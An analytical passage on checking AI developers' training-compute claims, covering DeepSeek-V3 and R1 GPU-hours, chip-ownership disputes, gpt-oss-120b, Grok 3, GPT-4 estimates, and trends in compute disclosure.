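Members of Congress repeated the estimate without these details. In April 2025 the House committee reported that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors, a number Claims Journal (2025) attributes to SemiAnalysis. A statement by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats went further and described DeepSeek as "reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". SemiAnalysis had estimated how many chips two companies could use for all purposes, not how many were used to develop DeepSeek.

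US officials have also made claims, but with fewer numbers. One told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around US export controls. Nvidia had said DeepSeek's work fully complied with them. In February 2026 another official said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026), but that allegation doesn't concern V3.

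Two later pieces of evidence come from outside the US government. One is a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a Chinese summary of the transcript, Liang said the company had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 H-class cards. A Serbian news item, *DeepSeek* (2026), adds that most of this had arrived in the previous month or two. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that institutional investors in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript was genuine.

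If Liang was right, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H100s at the start of 2026. SemiAnalysis had credited it with 20,000 H100s and H800s a year earlier, before counting any H20s. Both figures might be right if Liang left out chips that belonged to High-Flyer. SemiAnalysis may also have overestimated, or Liang may have understated the total. He was asking investors for money to buy more chips, and he had a reason not to mention any that reached China illegally. The investors can confirm what he said at the meeting, but not whether his number was right.

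The other evidence comes from V3's weights. Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026, describes how to recover traces of the weights a model had before training. DePue then searches for the hardware settings that would reproduce those weights. The method correctly identified the chips for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed them. It matches V3 to Hopper chips and DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, to Blackwell chips.

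For V3, this agrees with DeepSeek's account, and it is rare evidence about the run's hardware that doesn't depend on DeepSeek's word. But it can't settle whether DeepSeek used banned chips, because the H800, the H100 and the newer H200 all leave the same trace. It also identifies only the chips that created the starting values, which may not be the ones that did the training.

DePue also estimates that V3 needed 2,000–2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This adds much less, because he applies the 6ND rule to DeepSeek's own token count and assumes a utilization of 35%, which happens to be V3's implied MFU at the BF16 peak. He has therefore more or less recovered the figures that DeepSeek published.

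### The run as a share of the fleet

Even if SemiAnalysis was right about the chips, that wouldn't show that V3 took more than 2.788 million GPU-hours, because a fleet of that size supplies far more than that in a year. One GPU supplies 8,760 hours in a year, and DeepSeek's reported training equals about 57 days on 2,048 GPUs.

| Fleet | GPU-hours in a year | V3's share of the year | V3's share of the 57 days |
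|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 GPUs | 17.9 million | 15.5% | 100% |
| 10,000 GPUs | 87.6 million | 3.2% | 20% |
| 50,000 GPUs | 438 million | 0.6% | 4% |

The 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate could have completed V3's reported training more than 30 times in a year. Owning them is compatible with having used 2.788 million GPU-hours for one model, or ten times as many.

Metering the whole fleet would raise the same problem. If the fleet had 10,000 GPUs that were always allocated to some job, the meter would record 84.8 million GPU-hours a year beyond those DeepSeek declared for V3, even if the declaration were exactly right. With 50,000 GPUs, the excess would be 435 million. If V3 had actually used double the declared hours, other jobs' share of the smaller fleet's total would fall from 96.8% to 93.6%. Nobody could detect the discrepancy without knowing what those other jobs were.

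Even with Lambert's estimate for the experiments included, V3 would account for 8.4–13.9 million GPU-hours, or 10–16% of what 10,000 GPUs supply in a year. Trading, serving users and work on other models would have to explain the rest. An inspector could improve the comparison by looking only at the 57 days of the training run, but V3 would still use just a fifth of the 10,000 GPUs.

Chip ownership still matters. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, used the 2,788,000 hours in testimony to Congress but rejected the view that DeepSeek had shown large numbers of advanced chips to be unnecessary. A lab needs far more chips than its final run uses, both to test the ideas behind that run and to serve the model to users. This argument is about what a lab needs to compete, and it holds even if DeepSeek's figure is accurate.

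### What records would have settled it

The number of chips is, in principle, the simplest question to settle. An inspector would need a list of serial numbers and access to the data centres to check them. Nvidia's sales records would be a start, and the committee's leaders asked the company about its customers in 11 Asian countries. But any chips that DeepSeek bought through shell companies wouldn't appear under its name. A complete inventory would show whether Wang or SemiAnalysis was right without revealing anything about V3's training.

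To work out the full cost of developing V3, an inspector would need a log of every job on the fleet, labelled by purpose, and a decision about where development began. DeepSeek introduced V3's attention method in V2, for example, and Patel and colleagues say it took several months to develop. The same log would give different totals depending on whether the inspector charged that work to V2, charged it to V3, or divided it between them.

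Checking the disputed 2.788 million GPU-hours requires a narrower record, the job log of the 2,048-GPU cluster for late 2024. The log alone would show how long the cluster was busy, but not that the released weights came from those jobs or that DeepSeek did all the training there. To check both, an inspector would need checkpoints saved during the run and the training data used between them, and could then repeat a few short stretches to see whether the results matched.

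## DeepSeek-R1: outside estimates tested by a later disclosure

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, the accompanying paper gave no GPU-hours, FLOP or cost. DeepSeek published the GPU-hours that September, in the supplement to the Nature version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). By then Epoch AI had published an estimate and SemiAnalysis had drawn conclusions from the missing figures, so R1 is a rare case in which outsiders' claims can be checked against a later disclosure.

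R1 starts from V3-Base, which is V3 before post-training. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning alone, producing R1-Zero, which reasoned well but whose output mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to produce R1.

| Work | H800s and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
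| Creating fine-tuning data | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The sum is correct, and comes to 147,336 GPU-hours and $294,672 before rounding. The only discrepancy is in R1's training time, which DeepSeek describes as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours". Four days is 96 hours, which would raise the total to about $311,000.

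These hours seem to be elapsed time multiplied by the number of chips in the cluster. If so, they include time the chips spent waiting, unlike V3's pre-training total, which DeepSeek probably calculated from a steady speed. Nature says the authors provided the supplement and that it was not edited, so the figures still depend on DeepSeek having reported them accurately.

### What Epoch AI expected

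Epoch AI made its estimate in the January 2025 article that defended V3's reported hours. It started from how DeepSeek's method works. The model writes several answers to each question in a batch, software scores them, and the update favours answers that beat the average for their question. The number of tokens is therefore

updates × questions per update × answers per question × average length

Epoch used graphs in the R1 paper to estimate that training took about 8,000 updates, with answers averaging about 4,000 tokens. The paper didn't give the number of questions per update or answers per question, so Epoch used the figures from earlier DeepSeek work, 1,024 and 64. Epoch called this assumption the biggest uncertainty in its calculation. Multiplying the four numbers gives 2.1 trillion tokens.

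Epoch then assumed 8 FLOP per active parameter per token: four for the backward pass and four for generating the answer. Generation usually takes two, but Epoch doubled this because V3's attention requires an unusual amount of compute during generation. The total for R1-Zero was 6.1e23 FLOP, or about $1 million if chip utilization matched that of V3's pre-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about 500,000 GPU-hours.

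Epoch also estimated a cost of about $1 million for all of R1, including the later reinforcement learning. The later training would have added to the cost, but the borrowed batch size might have been too high, and Epoch thought its figure was about as likely to be an overestimate as an underestimate.

Epoch's estimate was 3.4 times the $294,000 that DeepSeek later disclosed. The two figures cover nearly the same work, since both leave out V3 and experiments. DeepSeek's includes 5,000 GPU-hours for creating data, which Epoch didn't count separately, but removing them only raises the factor to 3.5. In Epoch's database, an error of that size would fall just outside the range for a Confident estimate.

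### Two errors that nearly cancelled

Epoch's estimate agrees reasonably well with DeepSeek's disclosure on cost, but less well on the inputs. A revised version of the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), includes the settings that Epoch had to guess.

| | Epoch's estimate for R1-Zero | DeepSeek's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per update | 1,024 | 32 |
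| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Total answers | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |

Epoch assumed about 100 times too many answers. With the disclosed settings and the same average length, its formula gives 6.3e21 FLOP instead of 6.1e23. Longer answers could not make up the difference, because DeepSeek capped them at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and 65,536 after that. Even if every answer had reached the cap, the total would be 211 billion tokens, a tenth of Epoch's token total.

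But Epoch's estimate of GPU-hours was only five times too high, so the chips must have done far less computation per hour than Epoch assumed, about a twentieth as much if the average length was right. Epoch had calculated that MFU would have to fall to around 5% for R1-Zero to cost as much as V3's pre-training, and thought such low figures unrealistic. The real MFU was probably near or below 5%. Reinforcement learning still cost much less than pre-training, as Epoch had said, because DeepSeek did so little of it.

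Epoch also checked its estimate by pricing the 2.1 trillion tokens at DeepSeek's customer rates, which gave between $600,000 and $2.2 million. This check used the same token count as the estimate, so it couldn't reveal the error in that count, even though the result seemed to support the estimate.

The disclosed training settings for R1-Zero don't match the number of questions the paper lists. At 32 questions per update, 10,400 updates cover 332,800 questions, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a set of 208,000 questions, but the paper lists only about 88,000 reasoning questions. If R1-Zero trained on 1.6 passes through the smaller set, it generated even fewer answers, and Epoch's overestimate was larger.

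### Why 6ND fails for reinforcement learning

The 6ND rule covers one forward and one backward pass per training token, which together take about 6 FLOP per active parameter. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the tokens, which takes about 2 more FLOP per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek's system then ran the answers through a reference copy of the model, used to limit how far each update could drift, which took another 2. The total is about 10 FLOP per active parameter per token, before counting attention.

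The model also learns almost nothing from some of the answers it writes. If all 16 answers to a question get the same score, none is above average, so the update doesn't favour any of them. When DeepSeek created fine-tuning data, it had the model write several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. Generating the discarded answers used GPU time, but D doesn't include them because they were never used as training tokens.

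A developer could correct the FLOP count by recording how many tokens the model generated and how many it was trained on. Converting the FLOP count into GPU-hours is much harder, because a model generates an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. In pre-training, by contrast, the chips can process thousands of tokens of existing text together.

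Comparing R1-Zero with V3's pre-training shows how far GPU-hours and training compute can diverge. The R1-Zero column is based on an assumed average length of 4,000 tokens, taken from Epoch, and on 10 FLOP per parameter per token.

| | V3 pre-training | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 21 billion |
| FLOP, without attention | 3.29e24 | about 7.9e21 |
| GPU-hours | 2,664,000 | 101,000 |
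| Tokens per second per GPU | about 1,540 | about 58 |
| Implied MFU (BF16 peak) | 35% | about 2% |

V3's pre-training took about 400 times as many FLOP as R1-Zero's training but only 26 times as many GPU-hours. The 2% MFU estimate for R1-Zero is rough because the model's answers got longer late in the run. If answers averaged 8,000 tokens and the calculation included attention, the MFU would be around 6%.

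In their later work on research spending, Denain and Wu assume low utilization for reinforcement learning, but they give the range as 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The appendix range fits R1-Zero better.

Much of the lost time was probably spent waiting for the longest answers to finish. DeepSeek generated answers in rounds of 8,192, enough for 16 updates, so the whole run had 650 rounds. A round can't finish before its longest answer does. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which Epoch says DeepSeek served R1, an answer that reaches the 32,768-token cap takes 11 minutes, and one that reaches 65,536 takes 22. If every round had included one such answer, generation would have taken 143 of the 198 hours. The true figure is probably lower, since early answers were shorter and DeepSeek used a technique to speed up the longest ones. The system also had to move models in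 and out of GPU memory between generating, scoring and training.

An inspector who applied 6ND to R1-Zero's 21 billion tokens, at V3's pre-training speed, would expect about 3,800 GPU-hours. That would leave the other 97,000 or so, 96% of the total, unexplained. At the same speed, those hours could have trained a V3-sized model on 540 billion tokens. To tell slow reinforcement learning from hidden pre-training, the inspector would need the number and length of the answers and a measured generation speed. DeepSeek hasn't published the speed.

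### What SemiAnalysis read into the silence

In January 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that the R1 paper's omission of compute was "not an accident". They argued that reinforcement learning on this scale needs a lot of compute, especially to generate synthetic data, so disclosing the amount would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than its public story suggested.

They gave no number, so their inference is harder to test than Epoch's. The disclosure doesn't support it. R1 used 512 GPUs, a quarter of the cluster that trained V3, and creating the fine-tuning data took 3% of the project's GPU-hours. That share would be much larger if all the text the model generates during reinforcement learning also counted as synthetic data. Even so, the whole project used only about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3.

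A company hiding chips could also publish a false figure, so the supplement doesn't prove how many GPUs DeepSeek owned. But the disclosed settings make 512 GPUs believable, because each GPU had to handle only about 58 tokens per second, or roughly twice that with longer answers, and nothing about the run would have required a bigger cluster.

DeepSeek also disclosed in the supplement that it used A100s for preparatory experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters. CTV News reported this as the company's first acknowledgement that it owned A100s, though Patel and colleagues had already written that DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, bought 10,000 of them in 2021, before the export restrictions. DeepSeek didn't say how many A100-hours the experiments took, and its table includes only H800s.

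### What the $294,000 leaves out

The largest omission from the $294,000 figure is V3-Base, whose pre-training and context extension took 2.783 million GPU-hours. Training R1 from scratch therefore took about 2.93 million GPU-hours, or $5.86 million at DeepSeek's assumed price per GPU-hour, and the $294,000 is 5% of that.

Several headlines treated the $294,000, about 5% of the total, as the full cost of training. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* reported that training the model took $294,000 and 512 chips. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the figure with Dario Amodei's projection that a new model could cost more than $100 billion, and qualified it only afterwards. The two figures aren't comparable, because Amodei was talking about building a model and the $294,000 covers only modifying an existing one.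 Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly reported that the sum came on top of about $6 million for the base model, V3. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also noted that the figure excludes V3.

CTV News made a different error, reporting that R1 trained for a total of 80 hours on 512 chips, which leaves out R1-Zero's 198 hours. Multiplication reveals the omission, because 80 hours on 512 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs about $82,000, not $294,000.

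DeepSeek's table also omits six smaller models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's data. Each model was trained on the 4.3 billion tokens of data two or three times. By the 6ND rule, the six models together took between 6.9e21 and 1.0e22 FLOP, about as much as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. But at V3's pre-training speed, that much compute would take only 5,500–8,300 GPU-hours, compared with R1-Zero's 101,000.

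### Who pays for the teacher?

R1 depends on V3, but V3 also depends on an R1-series model, whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training. This is distillation, like Meta's use of Behemoth to teach Maverick. (The 5,000 hours for creating R1's fine-tuning data are a separate item that happens to be the same size.)

The teacher can't have been the finished R1 unless DeepSeek completed R1 well before releasing it. In its release list, DeepSeek (2025) dates R1-Lite, an earlier reasoning model, to 20 November 2024, V3 to 26 December and R1 to 20 January 2025. The two plausible candidates are an early version of R1, trained on V3-Base before DeepSeek finished V3's post-training, and R1-Lite or a similar model built on an older base. The first is possible because the reported R1-Zero and R1 runs add up to less than 12 days.

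DeepSeek hasn't said which model it used as the teacher, but that model's compute is in at most one of the two totals and possibly in neither. If the teacher was an early version of R1, its compute might be in the 147,000 hours, provided it came from the runs in the table. V3's 5,000 hours are too few to include it. If the teacher was R1-Lite, its compute would appear in neither disclosure.

The first possibility would barely change V3's total, since adding all 147,000 hours would raise it by about 5%. An older model could make a bigger difference, because a full count might also include the pre-training of its base model.

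According to Guo and colleagues, R1's fine-tuning data in turn reused examples from V3's. DeepSeek also used the finished V3 to rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning so that it was readable, to judge some answers and to help label preferences. It used an older model, V2.5, to write programs that generated tests for coding problems. The 5,000 GPU-hours for creating data may cover some of this work, but DeepSeek doesn't itemize them.

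DeepSeek says that some web pages in V3's pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it didn't deliberately add synthetic data. The compute that produced those answers was used outside DeepSeek, so even a complete log of DeepSeek's chip use wouldn't include it.

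## gpt-oss, GPT-4 and Grok 3: what can be checked when figures are missing

Meta and DeepSeek published enough for outsiders to compare the amount of training with the GPU-hours. For three other models, at least one of those figures is missing. OpenAI published GPU-hours for gpt-oss-120b but no exact token count. Elon Musk's company xAI described the cluster that trained Grok 3 and compared the model's compute with that of earlier models. OpenAI published nothing about GPT-4's training compute.

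| Published by the developer | gpt-oss-120b | Grok 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 5.13 billion | no | no |
| Training tokens | "trillions" | no | no |
| Chips | H100s, number not given | a cluster of 100,000 H100s | no |
| GPU-hours | 2.1 million | no | no |
| Training FLOP | no | only as a multiple of other models' | no |

### gpt-oss-120b: GPU-hours without a token count

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as a mixture-of-experts model that anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model's training run took 2.1 million H100-hours. The card doesn't give the utilization or the number format used in pretraining, so an outsider has to assume both.

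At the H100's BF16 peak, 2.1 million hours could supply 7.5e24 FLOP. At 30–40% utilization, the run would have done 2.2e24 to 3.0e24 FLOP. Dividing by six times the active parameters gives the number of tokens:

2.2e24 ÷ (6 × 5.13e9) ≈ 73 trillion tokens, and 3.0e24 ÷ (6 × 5.13e9) ≈ 97 trillion

If OpenAI trained in FP8 and reached 40% of that format's peak, the answer doubles to 194 trillion.

These would be unusually large amounts of text. DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion tokens, and Llama 4 Scout used about 40 trillion, more than any other model covered so far. "Trillions" would also be an odd description of nearly a hundred trillion tokens. Attention can't account for much of the excess. Half of the model's 36 layers attend to only 128 tokens, and if OpenAI trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, counting the attention computation in the other half would lower the estimated token count by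 about a tenth.

The smaller model in the same release gives another reason for doubt. gpt-oss-20b has 3.61 billion active parameters, 30% fewer than the larger model, but OpenAI reports that it needed "almost 10x fewer" hours, so a little over 210,000. At 30–40% utilization, that is enough time to train on 10–14 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount. OpenAI describes a single dataset for the two models. If it had trained both on the same number of tokens with the same efficiency, the smaller one would have needed about 1.5 million hours, seven times the reported figure. OpenAI may have given the smaller model less text, as Meta gave Maverick less than Scout. Otherwise, the larger model's hours must include slower training or additional work.

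Slower training could explain much of gpt-oss-120b's 2.1 million GPU-hours. Meta's published hours imply an MFU of 14% or less for Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b's active parameter count is in that range. It also has 128 experts in each layer, so its chips probably spent time passing tokens to one another. The published hours correspond to 34 trillion tokens at 14% MFU and 24 trillion at 10%.

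Additional work could explain the rest, or all of it. If OpenAI used 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta and DeepSeek did, the 6ND rule gives 4.6e23 FLOP. That would take 370,000 hours at 35% utilization, leaving 1.73 million hours, or 82% of the total, unexplained. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, because OpenAI used methods similar to o3's to train the model to reason. The unexplained hours are about 12 times what DeepSeek reported for R1, but only a quarter of what Reflection used on reinforcement learning for Beam. The model card lists the hours under pretraining and describes reinforcement learning separately, which counts against this explanation. But it attributes the hours to "the training run", which could mean all of the training.

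So the calculation is better evidence about what work the GPU-hours cover, or how efficiently OpenAI used them, than about how much text the model was trained on. The estimate of 73–97 trillion tokens would be right only if every GPU-hour went to pretraining, at a utilization that developers rarely reach with a model this small.

Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of open and closed models lists gpt-oss-120b at 4.9e24 FLOP and labels the entry "Confident". The table doesn't show how Epoch got this figure. Dividing it by 2.1 million GPU-hours gives 648 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is 66% of the BF16 peak or 33% of the FP8 peak. NVIDIA didn't reach 66% in short BF16 tests with Llama 3.1 8B, so Epoch probably assumed FP8 and a utilization of about a third.

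The listed figure of 4.9e24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120b looks too high. DeepSeek-V3, another MoE model trained mostly in FP8, averaged only 385 TFLOP/s, and by the 6ND rule the listed figure would mean 159 trillion training tokens. Epoch AI's study of research spending uses a more cautious 15–35% MFU, relative to the BF16 peak unless a developer reports FP8 training. That would give 1.1e24 to 2.6e24 FLOP, so the listed figure is nearly twice the top of the range. If the true count were 15 trillion tokens, the figure would be about ten times too high, well outside the factor of 3 that a Confident label allows. The label is meant to cover uncertainty about utilization, but not about what the GPU-hours include.

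### Grok 3: a cluster, a calendar and some multiples

xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the company's announcement, credits its Colossus cluster in Memphis with "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", without naming the models. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reports that xAI researchers put the compute at 10 to 15 times Grok 2's during the launch, and that xAI had built Colossus with 100,000 H100s. Musk had earlier given a multiple of 10 for pretraining alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. The higher multiple might therefore include reinforcement learning, but xAI hasn't explained the difference.

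xAI didn't publish the length of the run, but two dates limit it. Colossus came online over the Labor Day weekend at the start of September 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. Junge, in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, a blogger's summary of the launch, puts the end of pretraining in early January 2025. If all the pretraining took place on Colossus, it lasted at most about four months. (The 122 days that often appear in accounts of Colossus are the time xAI took to build it. By coincidence the two periods are almost the same length, so anyone who confuses them will get a reasonable-looking answer.)

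Running 100,000 GPUs for 120 days gives 288 million GPU-hours. At 30–50% of the BF16 peak, they could do 3.1e26 to 5.1e26 FLOP.

Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 is 4.64e26 FLOP. The entry in *Compute-intensive models* bases this on the training time on 100,000 H100s and on xAI's statements that Grok 2 used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 used around 15 times more than Grok 2. Over the full 120 days, 4.64e26 FLOP would require an MFU of 45%, which is high but possible.

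The second ground is much weaker than the first. The multiples start from GPT-4, whose compute is itself an estimate. If Grok 2 used only as much compute as Epoch estimates for GPT-4, a multiple of 10 would put Grok 3 at 2.1e26, less than half of Epoch's estimate. If GPT-4's compute were at the low end of Epoch's range, the result would be 8.2e25. Epoch also based its figure for Grok 2 partly on comparisons with Grok 3, so the ratio of 15.7 between its estimates for the two models does not confirm the ratio xAI gave.

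Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3 as the first model in its dataset with an estimated compute above 1e26 FLOP. That conclusion is fairly safe given the hardware. To stay below 1e26 FLOP over four months, 100,000 H100s would have had to average less than 10% utilization. At 30%, they would pass that threshold in 39 days. The conclusion depends on xAI having used most of the cluster for Grok 3, and owning a cluster doesn't mean using it for a single run, as the argument over DeepSeek's chips showed.

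The other available numbers don't narrow the estimate much further. The trade magazine R&D World reported about 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3, or 83 days on the whole cluster, without tracing the figure to an xAI document. Combined with Epoch's 4.64e26 FLOP, that figure would imply a BF16 utilization of 65%, so either the hours are too low, the FLOP are too high, or xAI trained partly in FP8.

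Epoch's figures for the next model, Grok 4, have a similar problem. Epoch estimated 246 million H100-hours by scaling up from Grok 3, and its 2026 table lists 5.0e26 FLOP. Together these imply an MFU of 57%, above the range Epoch considers typical. Epoch warns that xAI's public statements are "often vague" and that its own estimates of both quantities are uncertain. Like Meta's emissions figures, Epoch's figure of 310 GWh for Grok 4's electricity can't be used to check the hours, because Epoch calculated it from them.

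### GPT-4: an estimate from secondhand reports

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and even the details of its training cluster come from third-party reports. Epoch estimates that training took 2.1e25 FLOP, having roughly inferred the hardware and the length of the run from accounts by SemiAnalysis and others. Its database lists 25,000 A100s, each with a BF16 peak of 312 TFLOP/s. Those chips would need 31 days to do 2.1e25 FLOP at full speed, or 62 to 104 days at 30–50% utilization. That is a plausible length for a training run, but the reports could be wrong about the chips or the time and still give a plausible result.

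GPT-4's size and training data don't provide a separate check on its compute. SemiAnalysis reported that the model was trained on 13 trillion tokens. At that count, it would need about 270 billion active parameters for 6ND to give 2.1e25 FLOP. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the token count or released weights that would let anyone count the parameters. Agreement between the two calculations would be weak evidence anyway if the same informants supplied the inputs to both.

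Epoch's database has described the uncertainty in its GPT-4 estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP in two quite different ways. The estimate is labeled Speculative, which allows a factor of 31 in either direction. That gives a range from 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP, a factor of about 1,000. The bottom is slightly less than the compute for Llama 3.1 8B, and the top is more than Epoch's estimate for Grok 3. But the notes to the same entry give a 90% interval calculated specifically for GPT-4, from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP, which spans a factor of only about 5.

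The narrower interval is more useful, because nobody thinks GPT-4 took as little compute as an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The label is a coarse category for the whole entry, and Epoch AI sets it by whichever is most uncertain of the compute, the parameter count and the dataset size. GPT-4's dataset size is less certain than its compute. Epoch took the reported 13 trillion tokens, assumed that most were text and that OpenAI had repeated the text twice, and arrived at 4.9 trillion words. But Epoch also cites the compute estimate itself as an example of Speculative, so the dataset size doesn't fully explain the label. In the 2026 table the label is Likely, a factor of 10 either way, with the same central figure of 2.1e25 and no explanation for the change.

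Errors in this figure carry over to estimates for other models, because developers often describe their compute relative to GPT-4's, as with Grok 2 and Inflection-2.5. Inflection-2.5's developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4e24 FLOP by Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Epoch instead recorded 1.0e25, reasoning that the model had probably used at least as much compute as its predecessor, Inflection-2, which it outperformed. The developer had declared 1.0e25 FLOP for Inflection-2.

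The same reasoning also works in reverse. If 1.0e25 was 40% of GPT-4's compute, GPT-4 took 2.5e25, which is well inside Epoch's interval. This is weak outside evidence, since the newer Inflection model could have been better because of better data or methods, with no more compute than the old one. The estimate also depends on Inflection having known OpenAI's real figure.

### Estimating compute from test scores

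When there aren't even rumours about the hardware, Epoch uses the benchmark method it also tried on Llama 3.1 405B. For each available benchmark, such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute and finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score. Its estimate is the median of these compute values. Epoch used this method to estimate 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 3.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

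Developers differ in how much performance they get from each FLOP, so Epoch fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It then tested them on models with known compute. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was within about a third of the declared figure, and the results for the other models are given below.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
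|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, with its whole family | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, with its whole family | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 |

The method's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% range 1.1 to 5.0), which is accurate enough to sort models into rough sizes. It is less useful near a legal threshold such as the EU AI Act's 1e25 FLOP. GPT-4 Turbo's compute is estimated at 2.2e25 FLOP, for example, but with an average error the true figure could be about 1e25. In its survey, Epoch identified 33 models it believed were above 1e25 FLOP and another 22 it thought were below but couldn't confidently rule out.

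The more basic reason the method fails as a check on a developer's declaration is that an unusually high score could mean either hidden training or efficient training. This problem had already come up in the dispute over V3. In the case of DeepSeek-V2, an inspector who trusted the curve would accuse DeepSeek of concealing 3.6e24 FLOP, more than the 6ND count for all of V3's pretraining, when the likelier explanation is that V2 was efficient.

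The method is also circular, because many of the compute figures behind the curves come from developers. If every developer had understated its compute by half, the curves would shift by the same factor, and the false figures would fit them as well as true ones. Epoch asks users of its database to exclude score-based estimates when they study how performance depends on compute, because those estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

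The method is harder to use on newer models. Training techniques keep improving, so a curve fitted to older models overstates the compute of later ones, which is partly why Epoch gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch also doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering and may score higher than their training compute would suggest. That rules it out for gpt-oss-120b. With the same weights and training compute, the model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition without tools rose from 50.4% at its low reasoning setting to 92.5% at its high one.

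Outsiders can sometimes estimate training compute from its cost instead. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch inferred from this that training used between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP. That range is wide enough to include both GPT-4's training compute and two and a half times that of Llama 3.1 405B.

### Disclosure in 2026

Developers could publish most of the missing inputs in a sentence, but there is little sign that they are becoming more willing to. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined the documents for 41 language model releases from 17 families, up to the end of August 2026. They scored each release on 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining disclosure, taken from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Only two releases met the criterion for the compute used in final training, and only two met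 the one for how long development took.

In 24 comparisons of a release with the one before it in the same family, total scores fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. On the four compute criteria, releases gained credit six times and lost it ten times. Even OLMo 3, whose developer publishes its training data and code, lost the credit for final-training compute that OLMo 2 had received.

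Two out of 41 makes developers look more secretive than they are, because the criteria are strict. Some reports included GPU-hours or a compute budget but didn't explain the method or specify which stage of training the figure covered. The gpt-oss card, which wasn't in the sample, is a fair example of a report that doesn't specify the stage. The sample also favors developers, because all 41 releases have public weights. It excludes closed models such as GPT-5.5, whose parameters outsiders can't count.

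DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 out of 24 for each of its first three entries to 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2026. Most of the criteria concern data and methods, so the totals alone don't show that DeepSeek became less open about compute. Alibaba's Qwen models went from 5 to 3, then back to 5 with Qwen 3 in 2025, the latest Qwen release in the sample. The sample didn't include Moonshot's Kimi models.

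Epoch's 2026 table suggests how this affects outside estimates. It has compute figures for three open models from the second half of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.2e24 FLOP), GLM-4.7 (4.4e24) and a version of Qwen3 (4.8e24). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, has an estimate of 5.8e24, labelled Likely. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, all released between February and April 2026, have no estimates, though this may only mean that Epoch's staff hadn't got to them yet.

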